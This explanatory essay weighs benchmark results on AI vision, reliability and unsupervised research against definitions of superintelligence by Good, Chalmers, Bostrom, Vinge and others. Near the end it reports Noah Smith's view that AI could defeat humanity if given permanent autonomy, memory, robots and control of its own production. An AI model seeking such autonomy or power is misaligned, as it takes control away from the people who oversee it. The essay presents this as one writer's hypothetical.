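In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for easy questions that AI models still get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

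The best models can therefore answer nearly all these questions, but not every time. This matters for long jobs because a model that gets each of 100 steps right 97% of the time will complete all of them without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

The exam is biased against the models by design. The Google researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. People would also look unreliable if they were tested on optical illusions chosen the same way.

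Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap between people and AI models on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 answered 3 correctly.

Newer models have the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but the best score of any model was only 45.3% for recognising text in pictures and 50.0% for visual reasoning. Before adding GPT-6 Astra, the researchers gave eight other models three tries at every question, and all eight failed every try on 62% of the counting questions.

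*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of visual intuition. In 53% of them the model misread something visible, in 41% it missed something that the picture only implied, and in only 5% did it reason badly from the right facts. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so taking a vote among several models would correct few of these mistakes.

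Models do better than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) asked both about distances between objects in a scene. People were right 71% of the time when judging whether objects lay within a given distance, compared with 86% for GPT-6 Astra and 81% for Claude Fable 5.1. People also tended to forget to update the scene after something moved. The margins are rough because the two groups answered different subsets of the questions, but vision is evidently not a single ability that machines lack.

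### Research without supervision

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how much of the company's own research its agents can do unaided. In October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures had been 23% and 13%. The results depended heavily on the type of work:

| Type of task | Completed unaided |
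|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure, which cover August to October, come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may have come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over.

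Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024, even though a success rate of 46% would be very poor for a human employee. Speed and numbers probably explain much of this preference, since a researcher can start several agents at once and discard the failures. Finding the failures takes work, however, because tasks that look complete can contain mistakes.

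People also still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers who ran the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

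Agents did worse on open-ended research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August, tested AI agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but they dropped them after tests on poor data and rarely changed course afterwards. When criticised, they mostly added caveats. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The test covered only two cases, the reviewers knew that machines had written the papers, and stronger models have since appeared.

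Agents can thus fail at a research paper in the same year that a model settles the exponent of matrix multiplication. This is likely because developers can train models on computer-checked proofs, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research direction is promising. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI says these abilities may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, in which case models would solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

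### The definitions applied

| Definition | Evidence that AI meets it | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: far surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities | Proofs that no mathematician had found | Rejected research papers; miscounted shapes | No |
| Chalmers's AI+: more intelligent than the most intelligent human | Mathematics, physics problems, breadth of knowledge | Weak vision; no agreed overall measure | Depends on the weights |
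| Bostrom: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | Mathematics; persuasion in text | Too many exceptions | No |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI: reliably beats huge groups of experts at virtually all tasks | Possibly mathematics | Nearly everything else | No |
| Vinge's weak superhumanity: a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster | Fast work on proofs and code | No model matches a person across the board | Only for some tasks |
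| Vinge's strong superhumanity: more than a faster human mind | New central ideas in proofs | Human ideas and large amounts of computing may explain them | Plausible in mathematics |

A machine fails Good's definition if it falls short in even one intellectual activity. AI falls short in judging which research directions are promising, which is plainly an intellectual activity. This matters to Good's argument because his intelligence explosion depends on machines designing better machines, and that judgment is part of the design work. Miscounting coffee mugs is arguably a trivial exception, since a blind mathematician cannot count them by sight either.

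Whether AI+ has arrived depends on how much each ability counts. On a measure made up of written exams, the best models would probably beat any individual, because nobody is an expert in every subject. On a measure that gave equal weight to sight, long projects and learning on the job, a person could still score higher. Chalmers's single value for intelligence cannot settle the question, because present systems are much better at some abilities than others.

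The bar for ASI is the highest in the table, yet mathematics may be the one field where AI has reached it. Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and the technology of 2010 might have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has organised such an effort, so the comparison remains hypothetical. The definition also requires reliable success. OpenAI's release of 706 significant results at once in October suggests that the successes are not just luck, but judging reliability would also require knowing how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

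Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI, their term for the median human level. Present systems may have reached the highest level in mathematics before reaching the lowest level overall, although ranking the definitions suggests that a machine will reach the levels in order.

Vinge's two terms, weak and strong superhumanity, fit present systems poorly because the systems' abilities are uneven. Weak superhumanity requires a mind equivalent to a human's but faster, and a system that proves theorems faster than people but cannot reliably count the regions in a drawing is not equivalent to a human mind at any speed. If people could not have found the ideas in the new proofs with the same amount of thought, the models are strongly superhuman in mathematics but still below the human level elsewhere.

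### Is superintelligence already here?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI is already superintelligent despite this unevenness. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published on Noahpinion in March 2026, he argued that computers had been far better than people at calculation and memory for decades, but could do little with these strengths because they could not handle language and concepts. In his view, language models combined roughly human-level language with superhuman speed and memory, and so could do things no person can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes or being an expert in every subject at once.

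Smith pointed out that humans are uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit hears differences between sounds that he cannot. Nobody concludes from this that humans are not truly intelligent, and these weaknesses did not stop humans from taking over the planet. He suspected that AI may never become much better than people at judgment, taste or conversation, because people may already be close to the limit of what is possible. He observed that Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a film.

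Smith's argument works against anyone who demands that AI be superior at everything before taking its power seriously, but it works less well as an account of superintelligence. Humans lost little by lacking a rabbit's hearing, because it does not help anyone build a civilisation, whereas AI's weaknesses include consistency and open-ended research, which matter for progress. Smith wrote that AI could probably defeat humanity if it also had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and full control of its own production. Long-term memory is a mental ability, and on many definitions a system without it is not yet generally intelligent. His standard may also be too broad, since a person with a PhD and a 1993 workstation also combined human language with superhuman calculation.

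Smith asks whether AI can do important mental work that no person can, and the proofs of November 2026 make his answer much stronger than it was in March. Genewein and colleagues require breadth, asking whether AI can do virtually everything better, while Kelly and colleagues require reliability, asking whether people can count on it to do simple things every time. Those two questions matter more than Smith's to an employer deciding whether to leave an AI system unsupervised.

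An executive order of September 2026 tells US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the term as they use it does not indicate whether a system has passed humans. Even a chess program such as Deep Fritz would count. The order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Business Today contrasts the order's usage with Bostrom's, in which AI is the broad category and superintelligence a hypothetical level within it.
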